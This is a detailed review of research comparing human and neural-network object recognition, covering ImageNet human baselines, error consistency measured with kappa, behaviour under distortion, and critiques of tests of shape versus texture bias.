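Three of the five first spent three months building the labels. They marked each of 182,597 answers that 72 networks had given for 40,683 images as right or wrong. They stayed away from these images for the next six months. In October 2019 all five began two months of training on 3,000 other images. They practised on groups of classes they found difficult, such as terriers or monkeys, with immediate feedback on each answer. They also wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart, and a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience helped them with hard cases.

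The test had 2,000 images, half from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, which four of the researchers had built for a 2019 study by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The labellers could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. They spent a median of 26 seconds on an image, and up to 40 minutes on a single one. Afterwards they checked the human answers, which were mixed with answers from networks to make it harder for the labellers to favour their own.

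The table shows multi-label accuracy for the five people and three of the networks. The last two columns leave out animals and other organisms.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
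| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

FixRes, the best network, was more accurate on ImageNet than Humans A and B but less accurate than C, D and E. Whether it had reached human-level accuracy in 2020 therefore depends on which of these five similarly trained colleagues it is compared with. It trailed D by 0.2 points, or two images. It trailed E by more, and a statistical test on their paired answers suggests that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.037). The three people who built the labels might have remembered some of them, but D and E had never seen the test images before.

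The networks of early 2015, which had supposedly overtaken people, were 3 to 9 percentage points less accurate than these five labellers. They had therefore passed a baseline that people could raise considerably with practice. The labellers had trained far longer than A1, so we can't conclude that A1 would have beaten the networks under the same rules.

People did much better on objects than on animals. All five people scored at least 97.0% on ImageNet's objects, and the best reached 99.1%, while FixRes scored 95.0%. Nine of the ten images that all five people got wrong showed dogs, and the tenth showed a monkey. All 72 networks got the same 27 images wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, including a cup and a nail. The decision in 2012 to add 90 dog breeds to the list therefore helped the networks relative to people, and a list with more objects and fewer dogs would have widened the gap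 between them.

### New photographs of the same classes

ImageNetV2 tests whether a classifier does as well on new photographs as on the ones researchers have used for years. A difference between the images a system was trained or tested on and those it is later used on is called a distribution shift. This shift is mild, since the two sets have the same classes and were collected the same way, and most people would struggle to tell which set a photograph came from.

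The networks in the table nevertheless lost between 5.3 and 8.4 points, while every person stayed within one point of their ImageNet score. FixRes lost 5.9 points despite pretraining on a billion Instagram photographs, so a much larger training set did not prevent the drop.

People's scores suggest that the new photographs are not simply harder. Four of the five people scored lower on them, but only by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 images. Their scores were far enough below 100% for a larger fall to show. Human A made eight errors per 100 images on ImageNet and nine on ImageNetV2, while AdvProp, which had been more accurate than A on ImageNet, made six and then twelve.

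A classifier can match people on one set of photographs and fall behind them on another set gathered in the same way. The best network was about as accurate as the five people tested on ImageNet, but on ImageNetV2 the least accurate person beat the best network.

### The mistakes that remain

Two years later, networks had passed the best of the five labellers. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined the mistakes they still made. ViT-3B, a network with 3 billion weights, made 676 apparent mistakes on the roughly 20,000 validation images with multiple labels, and five reviewers went through them all.

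Some of the network's answers took research to judge. It had called a yellow car a taxi, although nothing else about the car suggested one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that its taxis were the same model, with the same style of number plate. The paper's title comes from a photograph of unbaked bagels that was labelled "dough" and that the network called "bagel".

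The reviewers struck 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) from the list because the network was right, the picture was unclear or the original label was wrong. They judged about 40% of the remaining 378 to be major mistakes, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. In one, the network labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. The network made major mistakes on fewer than 1% of all the images.

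The reviewers also sorted the 378 by type:

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | 64.0% | A kuvasz called a Great Pyrenees (both large white dogs) |
| Naming a listed class that resembles something not on the list | 14.3% | A chinchilla called a hamster |
| Naming something the surroundings suggest | 13.8% | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer |
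| Failing on an unusual example of a class | 7.9% | An odd-looking stove called a hamper |

Most of the remaining errors are of a kind that A1 and the five labellers also made. The chinchilla mistake happened because the test has no class for chinchillas. The desktop computer mistake is different, because a person looking for a computer would notice that there wasn't one.

Vasudevan and colleagues then compared the networks with Human E on the 1,000 ImageNet photographs from the 2020 test. They used their own corrected labels and E's existing answers. Human E scored 97.4%, ViT-3B 97.8%, and a second network, Greedy Soups, 98.6%. On objects alone, E scored 99.0% and Greedy Soups 98.8%, a difference of about one photograph. The networks' overall lead came from animals and other organisms, on which E scored 95.4% and Greedy Soups 98.4%.

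The corrections helped the networks more than they helped E, whose score rose by only 0.1 points. The reviewers rechecked answers from the two networks that an earlier panel had rejected, and accepted 158 of ViT-3B's, about three in ten. They didn't do this for E's rejected answers. If they had, and had accepted the same share, E would have scored about 98.2%, between the two networks. The real figure might be lower, since E's errors were mostly on animals, whose labels are less open to dispute than a label like "dough". The networks' lead over E is small enough to depend on who rechecks the answers and which ones they recheck.

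Reviewing mistakes by hand is slow, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to do it for 962 networks. The program first accepts any answer that names something in the picture. It then checks the remaining answers for four possible explanations, starting with the mildest: the answer and a correct class belong to the same one of 161 groups of easily confused classes; the picture shows something unlisted that resembles the answer; the object is an unusual example of its class; or the answer is something that often appears alongside a correct class, as skis do with a ski mask. It counts a mistake with none of these explanations as a model failure.

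Of the 378 mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues had reviewed, the program classified 62 (16%) as model failures, far fewer than the 40% that the reviewers called major. The two figures measure different things, because a mistake can be easy to explain even if hardly anyone would make it. For example, the program does not count it as a model failure when a network reports a computer on a desk that has none, since computers and desks go together, but a person may still find the answer absurd.

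Across the 962 networks, the share of mistakes without an excuse fell as accuracy rose. For man-made objects, it fell about three times as fast once accuracy had passed 93%. More accurate networks thus tend to make milder mistakes as well as fewer of them. Vasudevan and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Major mistakes made up 41% of ViT-3B's mistakes and 36% of Greedy Soups', a difference that could be chance. But they compared only two networks, both near the top in accuracy. The larger sample is better evidence of a trend, provided that "mild" is understood as the program defines it.

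### Other tasks, other baselines

In all these tests, people had to learn ImageNet's list. Psychologists at the University of Plymouth varied the task instead. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) used photographs from ObjectNet, a collection that shows household objects in unusual positions and places, such as a plate on a bed. CoCa, a vision-language model from 2022, was the most human-like of the networks they tested.

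In the first experiment, 25 people saw each picture for 50 or 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask, and chose from ten names. The short exposure was meant to limit people to a single quick pass through the visual system, which is roughly how the networks process an image. CoCa chose among the same categories. In the second experiment, people typed any word they liked, and CoCa had to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. One group again had 50 milliseconds, while another looked for as long as it wanted. The results for whole photographs were as follows:

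| Task for people | People | CoCa |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from ten names after 50 milliseconds | 86% | 92% |
| Choose from ten names after 200 milliseconds | 92% | 92% |
| Type any name after 50 milliseconds | 71% | 70% |
| Type any name with no time limit | 94% | 70% |

CoCa is ahead of people, level with them or 24 points behind, depending on the row. No row is the definitive comparison. Fifty milliseconds is close to the limit of what people can consciously see, so the first row handicaps them heavily. The last row may handicap the network, which has to pick "mug" from 1,000 classes while people write what they would normally call the object.

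The choice of pictures also favoured people. For the second experiment, the researchers kept only photographs that eight volunteers had all given the same name, so a high human score was likely. The 94% shows that people easily name clear pictures of mugs and bananas, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on photographs in general.

A third experiment shows that human accuracy depends heavily on who is tested, even when the task requires no knowledge of dogs. The researchers showed 398 people the second experiment's photographs for 50 milliseconds each, with nine names to choose from. The average was again 86%, below CoCa's 92%, but the standard deviation between people was 13.5 points, with some people scoring far above or far below the network.

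The Plymouth study did not test any model from 2025 or 2026, and it lists a human test with all 1,000 classes as future work. Older human scores can't replace that test. Comparing GPT-5.4's score on ReImageNet with Human E's from 2020 would show little about which of them recognises objects better, because GPT-5.4 was tested on different images, without the list of classes, and was scored against labels that other people had made by different rules.

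### What a claim has to specify

Anyone who claims human-level accuracy needs to specify which people were tested, how they prepared, the task (including the possible answers, the number of guesses and the time allowed), the labels, and the set of photographs. For ImageNet, such a claim might read: "In 2022, Greedy Soups gave an accepted answer for 98.6% of 1,000 validation photographs, with one guess per photograph from 1,000 classes, scored against labels corrected that year. The best of five researchers, after two months of training, had scored 97.4%."

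That is a real but narrow achievement for a machine. It doesn't show how the network would compare with a dog breeder at identifying dogs, or with anyone on photographs taken later. Shankar and colleagues warned that their own scores were not the best people could do, and that more training would probably raise them. They recommended that researchers report accuracy on dogs, other animals and objects separately, because a single average hides that people and networks make mistakes on different kinds of images.

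## Whether humans and machines make the same mistakes

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but fail on entirely different images. Shankar and colleagues' test suggested that people and networks may fail on different kinds of images. Nearly all the photographs that all five people misclassified showed dogs, while most of those that all 72 networks misclassified showed objects. Researchers measure how much the failures overlap by comparing answers image by image.

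### Measuring shared errors

Counting the images on which two classifiers agree is not enough, because accurate classifiers agree on most images by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that allows for this and called it error consistency. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters, and applies it to whether each answer is right or wrong:

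κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share expected by chance, which is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) for classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂.

Take two classifiers that each get 80 of 100 images right. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa then depends on how many of their 20 failures they share:

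| Shared failures | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

Four shared failures are what chance would produce, so kappa is 0 there.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that if one of two equally accurate classifiers copied the other's result, right or wrong, on some images and answered independently on the rest, kappa would equal the share of images it copied. If each failed on 20 of 100 images and kappa were 0.375, the second classifier would share ten of the first one's failures, 7.5 by copying and 2.5 by chance.

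Two classifiers can have a high kappa and still work in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of sorting programs, which can return the same list using different methods. A low kappa is more informative, since classifiers that used the same method should find the same images hard.

### Quick looks at distorted pictures

People and networks both classify about 96% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly when choosing among 16 broad categories, such as car, dog and chair. That leaves few errors to compare, so Geirhos and colleagues used altered pictures that ten people had classified in an earlier experiment. Some were line drawings, some were black silhouettes, and others, called cue-conflict images, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the 16 categories.

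The networks had been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers converted their outputs into scores for broader categories. The score for "dog", for example, was the average of the outputs for all the dog breeds. All the networks were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

On the 1,280 cue-conflict images, the results were as follows:

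| Comparison | κ |
|---|---|
| Person and person (average) | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) and person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S was designed to resemble the primate visual system, and it had ranked first on a benchmark of brain-likeness. Its errors nevertheless closely matched ResNet-50's and hardly matched people's. On the line drawings, the highest kappa, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from a different family.

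More accurate networks were not reliably more human-like. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had higher kappa on the silhouettes, but lower kappa on ordinary photographs, though only two people had classified the photographs. Accuracy made no difference to kappa on the line drawings or the cue-conflict images.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks were very likely using different strategies. They also saw a practical drawback in the networks' similarity, since combining several networks, as the record-setting entries of 2015 did, helps less when they all fail on the same images. Combining a person and a network that make different mistakes helps more.

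In 2021, Geirhos and other colleagues extended the comparison to 52 networks and 17 kinds of altered image, including noisy, low-contrast and stylised pictures. Usually four to six people classified each kind. A patterned mask followed each picture to limit how long the brain could process it. These experiments became a benchmark called model-vs-human, on which the average kappa between two people is 0.43. People again agreed more with each other than with any network, by about 0.2. The network closest to people was a version of CLIP, the vision-language model.

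### Ranking distortions by difficulty

A benchmark average combines pictures that are slightly blurred with pictures that nobody can recognise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, separated them by measuring how much harder each distortion makes the task for people. They first converted each accuracy a into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a distortion is then

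Δ = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / standard deviation without it.

Without distortion, the logit of people's accuracy averaged 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, so a distortion that cuts people's accuracy to that level scores (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6. The same scale works for blur, noise and low contrast, although each is controlled by a different kind of setting.

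The scores fell into four groups: no meaningful change, mild distortion, severe distortion, and distortion so strong that people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of their comparison with models because people's errors on those pictures follow no pattern.

They also compared the wrong names that people and models gave. Error consistency doesn't distinguish between wrong names. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it an oven, both answers count as wrong. Misclassification agreement, which Xu, Dickens and three others had introduced in 2025, covers only the images that both classifiers get wrong. It also uses kappa, but counts agreement only when the wrong names are the same. Suppose two classifiers get the same ten images wrong and give the same wrong name on six, when one match would be expected by chance. Their misclassification agreement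 is (0.6 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.56.

Under mild distortion, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong name, so the images seem to contain misleading cues that lead many people to the same mistake. Under severe distortion, people still agreed to some extent on which images were hard, but their wrong names varied more. At very low contrast, for instance, they agreed strongly on which images they could recognise but very little on what the others showed.

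A third measure compares the distribution of errors, such as how often cats are mistaken for dogs and how often for bears. The two sets of answers can be about different images, so Xu and colleagues could use the measure to compare different distortions. People's error distributions depended much more on how hard a distortion was than on its type. Averaging over all strengths of blur therefore combines very different error distributions.

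Xu and colleagues tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, vision-language models, and vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. For each model, they averaged the two kinds of agreement with people and divided that average by the agreement between people.

Under mild distortion, the convolutional networks were more human-like than the transformers, though the transformers were usually more accurate on undistorted pictures. Under severe distortion, the transformers were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' agreement with people fell close to zero in several conditions. (The paper's introduction swaps the two families, but its abstract and statistical tests support the order given here.) Vision-language models did well under both mild and severe distortion.

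The convolutional networks may have done well on mildly distorted pictures because mild distortion preserves both an object's texture and its shape, which usually indicate the same category. A network that relies on texture can therefore fail on the same pictures as a person who relies on shape. Severe distortion removes fine texture, so performance drops most in the networks that depend most on it.

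The vision-language models differed from the other families in training data as well as design, and Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of architecture and training. They also counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the nine transformers. The gap between people and models is clearer than the ranking of the model families. On some distortions, a few models came close to people in the wrong names they gave, but overall no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

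### What a little blur changes

For some time, the most human-like model on the model-vs-human benchmark was Imagen, which generates pictures from text but can also classify them. Its kappa with people was 0.31. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported this in 2023 and suggested that the cause might be its training to generate images, or the noise that this training adds to them. The first explanation, if correct, would have supported the theory that human vision also works partly by generating expectations of what it sees.

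Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave a simpler explanation in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. The researchers shrank pictures the same way, or blurred them instead, before giving them to a version of CLIP that cannot generate images. Low-pass filters like these keep coarse patterns and remove fine ones. Without retraining the model, the researchers compared its answers with those of people who had seen the pictures unblurred.

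| | κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

Blurring reduced the distance between the best model and people from 0.12 to 0.06. It also made the model rely more on shape than on texture. Most of the other models that Wolff and colleagues tried also became more human-like, but past a certain point, more blurring made them less so.

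The improvement probably comes from the way people saw the pictures. The eye blurs light a little, and people who see a picture for only 200 milliseconds are much less sensitive to fine detail than to coarse patterns. A network receives every pixel at full precision. When Wolff and colleagues filtered the pictures to match published measurements of human sensitivity at short viewing times, kappa was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur.

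Blurring lowered the model's accuracy to exactly the human level, but that alone does not explain why kappa rose. If the extra errors had fallen on random images, kappa would have dropped to roughly 0.24, with the benchmark treated as a single test. Many of the new errors must therefore have fallen on images that people also get wrong.

Imagen's score is no longer good evidence that generative training has an effect, though the experiment doesn't rule one out. The experiment also makes comparisons between architectures harder to interpret, because blurring helped some models much more than others, especially those that cut the image into small patches. Xu and colleagues ranked their three families on pictures without this extra blur, so part of the difference between families may come from how much each uses detail that people could not take in.

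### Models that match people on silhouettes

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested the latest multimodal language models, which Xu and colleagues had not. They used 80 of the silhouettes that the ten people had classified. The average kappa between pairs of these people was 0.489. Four of the 45 models exceeded it: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493).

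On at least one task, a few models now share errors with people about as much as people do with one another. The study reports this as parity, not as evidence that the models are more human-like than people are, because the margin of error with 80 images is wide and includes the human value even for Claude Opus 4.6.

Of the 34 models that beat the human accuracy of 71.9%, 30 had a kappa below the human value, meaning their mistakes were less like a person's. Newer versions did not consistently make more human-like mistakes either. Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Opus 4.6 (81% compared with 78%), but its mistakes on the silhouettes matched people's less closely, with a kappa of only 0.329.

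Silhouettes also make this kind of similarity easier to achieve, because shape is the only cue they offer. On *LAION-C* (2025), a newer set of distorted images made to test models trained on huge web collections, kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The paper concludes that the differences in behaviour are still quite large.

### How far to trust the numbers

Kappa only partly corrects for the effect of accuracy. Suppose one classifier gets 95 of 100 images right and another gets 60. Even if the second misclassifies all five images that the first got wrong, they still disagree about 35 images, and kappa can't exceed 0.15. If one classifier makes no errors, kappa is 0 however well the other does. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have similar accuracies while a person and a network often don't, which gives human pairs a built-in advantage.

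*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) makes the same objection and attributes the low kappas between people and networks at least partly to differences in accuracy. It also questions the high kappas between networks, attributing them to biases in the networks' decoders, which turn a network's internal description of an image into an answer. In its own comparison, networks agreed with each other about as much as two monkeys did, with kappas of 0.23 and 0.22. It is therefore less certain than it seemed in 2020 that networks are more like each other than people are.

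Differences in accuracy can't explain the whole gap between people and networks, though. In the 2020 silhouette experiment, people averaged 75% and networks 54%, accuracies that would still have allowed a kappa of about 0.56. The blurred CLIP model had the same average accuracy as people but agreed with them less than they agreed with each other. This comparison isn't perfect, because matching averages can hide differences on particular distortions. Among Athreya and Malladi's models, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 had accuracies within two points of each other but kappas of 0.395 and 0.589.

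A model that is more accurate than people must get some images right that people get wrong, which lowers its kappa. Wolff and colleagues calculated that a model can reach a kappa of at most 0.674 on the model-vs-human benchmark, and only with an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, kappa must approach 0. A low kappa for a very accurate model may therefore mean only that it makes too few errors to share many with people.

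Small samples are another weakness. When Klein and colleagues simulated two classifiers with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, as large as the gap between people and networks in the 2021 experiments. They then recalculated the 2021 results thousands of times, each time drawing the images again at random from the originals. The gap remained, because it rests on many experiments together, but they could not distinguish any model from its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that uses the same human data, any of the top ten models except the first could have been second. For future experiments, they recommend at least 1,000 images per classifier and an accuracy of around 75%.

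Only ten people classified the silhouettes, a small sample however many images they saw. Kappa for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so the human average might have been different with other volunteers. Athreya and Malladi checked one possible bias by comparing each person with the average of the other nine, just as they had compared each model with the average of all ten. The result was 0.487, almost the same as the average over pairs, which shows that they held models and people to the same standard.

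People in the Plymouth experiments did much better with no time limit than after a brief glimpse, so many of the errors in a fast test are ones people would not make with a longer look. Wolff and colleagues defend the 200-millisecond limit by arguing that, with more time, people make so few errors that kappa becomes unstable, and the remaining errors are often lapses of attention or slips of the hand. People also move their eyes around the picture and start to reason about it, which is a different task from recognising it at a glance. These are good reasons to use brief exposures to study early vision, but the results don't show whether a network fails on the same images as someone who can study a photograph for a minute.

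### Judging which pictures are alike

Researchers also study whether people and machines judge similarity in the same way, which is a separate question from whether they make the same mistakes. In the usual test, the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures, such as a spaniel, a cat and a lorry, and picks the one least like the other two. The THINGS project has collected 4.7 million such choices for photographs of 1,854 objects.

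To find a network's odd one out among three pictures, researchers calculate how similar the network's vectors are for each pair. The odd one out is the picture outside the most similar pair. Researchers can also turn the three similarities into probabilities with softmax. If the similarities are 2 for spaniel and cat, 1 for spaniel and lorry, and 0 for cat and lorry, the lorry is the odd one out with probability 0.665.

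The task has no correct answer, so error consistency doesn't apply. Researchers instead compare the model's choices with people's, and people often disagree with each other. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) reports that two people who judge the same three pictures make the same choice only about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for random choices.

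A model can resemble people on one task and not on another. Athreya and Malladi tested their models on silhouettes and on 500 odd-one-out problems from THINGS. Claude Opus 4.6 made the most human-like errors on silhouettes, but it matched people's most common choice on only 40% of the odd-one-out problems. Always picking the picture in the same position would have scored 39%. GPT-5 Nano was less accurate than people on silhouettes and had a kappa of only 0.292, but it matched people on 55% of the odd-one-out problems, the second-best result among the 45 models.

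In a large comparison, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks matched human choices much better if researchers first adjusted the networks' vectors to fit a large sample of those choices. The two that did best were very different, one trained to match images with text and the other a supervised classifier.

Avitan and Golan tested whether a good score after such an adjustment identifies the right model of human judgement. They fitted 20 networks to the human data and had each one generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as people show. Then they fitted all 20 networks from scratch to each artificial data set. If the method worked, the network that produced the choices should have predicted them best. It did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of choices to learn from. The adjustment makes different networks resemble each other, so a network that predicts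 people's choices well after being adjusted may have organised the pictures quite differently beforehand.

The adjustment may still help build better networks. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* paper by Muttenthaler and a different group of colleagues as evidence that aligning machine and human representations at several levels of abstraction makes networks more robust. A more robust network makes fewer errors on altered pictures, but its remaining errors may differ from people's.

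## Shape, texture, background and other cues

People and networks can also differ in what they use to recognise an object. An elephant has a distinctive outline, wrinkled grey skin and, in many photographs, grassland or a zoo enclosure around it. Each of these is a cue, a property of the picture that helps identify the object. In an ordinary photograph the cues agree, so the answer "elephant" doesn't show which ones a classifier used. To find out, researchers make the cues conflict or remove them one at a time.

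### The cat with elephant skin

In 2019, Geirhos and five colleagues published the best-known test of this kind, using the cue-conflict images that later served to measure shared errors. One image shows the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Anyone who answers "cat" has followed the shape, and anyone who answers "elephant" has followed the texture. Shape bias summarises the answers:

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ),

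where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. If a network follows the shape on 150 images, the texture on 450 and neither on 400, its shape bias is 150/600, or 0.25.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, put the human result at 95% for shape and report that standard networks such as ResNet-50 typically follow texture 70 to 80% of the time. Such results are still usually taken to mean that people recognise objects by their shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise them by their surface texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) repeats this interpretation and reports that, in its own cue-conflict test, ordinary networks favoured texture while networks trained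 with the help of language favoured shape.

The images came from a style-transfer program, which keeps the content of one picture and gives it the visual statistics of another. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) count 160 shape pictures and 48 texture pictures among the test's source pictures. The test has 16 categories, so all the textures for a category such as "elephant" come from just three pictures.

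### Objections to the test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the program that made the test images copied colours and pieces of outline as well as texture. One image combines the shape of a boat with the "texture" of a chair, although chairs have no typical texture. A network that classifies this image as a chair may have recognised part of a chair's outline.

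The program also spread the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupied only part of it. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from every position, so texture had an advantage. Doshi and colleagues tested this effect by removing the texture from the background and leaving it inside the object. Shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks, although the shapes had not changed. The rise was about as large as the one from training networks on restyled pictures, in which texture no longer predicts the category.

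Another objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to look for matching shapes. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead, but their experiment had no conflicting cues, so it doesn't show how much the icons affected people's answers.

Kim and colleagues found another reason to doubt the figure for humans. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes or the textures in samples of the images. Agreement among participants, measured with a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures. People who can't tell what a texture belongs to will name the shape even if they don't generally prefer shape.

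The ratio also doesn't show how often a network identifies either cue. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that identifies 80% and 20%. Many networks are closer to the first case. When choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. When the researchers considered only the test's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%, so half the answers still matched neither cue. Kim and colleagues object to this restriction because it replaces the network's real first choice with another. But people in the original experiment also had only 16 categories to choose from, so the restriction at least gives people and networks the same task.

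### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues preferred to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when a cue is removed. When cues conflict, a network may follow texture because it is conspicuous, even if the network doesn't need texture to classify ordinary photographs.

They took 800 photographs in 16 categories, most of which a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a grid of nine squares and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a handle, they shuffled 36 smaller squares. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and no one saw more than one version of the same picture.

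The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

| | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
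| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when small squares of the image were shuffled. Shuffling keeps the texture inside each square intact, so a network that recognised objects mainly by texture should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mostly on local shape. They say this may also explain the 2019 result, because the "textures" in that test contained local shape.

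However, comparing 28% with 80% is not quite fair because the alterations were not equally strong. The researchers found that smoothing at nearly the same setting left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the squares meet. A filter that removed all the texture might have reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by much more than a fifth.

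Comparing people with networks on the same altered pictures avoids this problem. When the pictures were smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. The network therefore depended on texture far more than people did, even if it depended more on local shape than on texture.

Training made a large difference. The two ResNet-50s have the same design, but the one trained with a modern procedure kept 62% of its accuracy under the finest shuffling. CLIP came close to people in every column. Modern training did not help every design equally. A version of EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

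Kim and colleagues think that this method, too, fails to account fully for fine texture. Their alternative has 6,000 pictures from 20 categories, ten that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Each picture presents one cue in as pure a form as the researchers could manage. They score a network by where it ranks the right class among all 1,000:

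sensitivity = average of 1/r,

where r is the rank. Three pictures on which the right class comes first, second and fourth give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Texture preference is then texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.77 on the 2019 images and 0.49, or practically no preference, on the new ones. But the two tests measure different things, since a network may recognise pure shapes and pure textures equally well and still follow texture when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues also judged their test partly by whether it showed the effects they expected from various training methods, so its agreement with those expectations is weak evidence that it is right.

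Their sensitivity scores help with an old disagreement about whether shape or texture makes networks accurate. When preference was measured with the 2019 images, ResNet-50s that were more accurate on ImageNet had a stronger texture preference, but across different network designs, the more accurate networks had a stronger shape preference. With the new scores, more accurate ResNet-50s were better at recognising both shape and texture.

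### Recognising the whole arrangement

None of these tests shows whether a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi and colleagues tested this with visual anagrams, using an image generator to make 16 square tiles that form one animal in one arrangement and another animal when rearranged, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so a network can't tell them apart by texture.

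A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals. There are nine animals to choose from, so guessing succeeds on one pair in 81, or about 1.2%. The test has 72 pairs:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (vision-language model) | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Supervised vision transformer of the same size | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% |

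SigLIP and the supervised transformer are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP solved 56 pairs and the transformer only 17. ResNet-50 solved 12. The best networks approached the score of people who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds.

BagNet-33, a network that cannot combine information across more than 33 pixels, solved only four pairs, as expected, but it classifies 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Most ImageNet photographs can therefore be classified from small pieces, without any knowledge of how the pieces fit together, so training a network to do well on ImageNet only weakly favors learning whole shapes.

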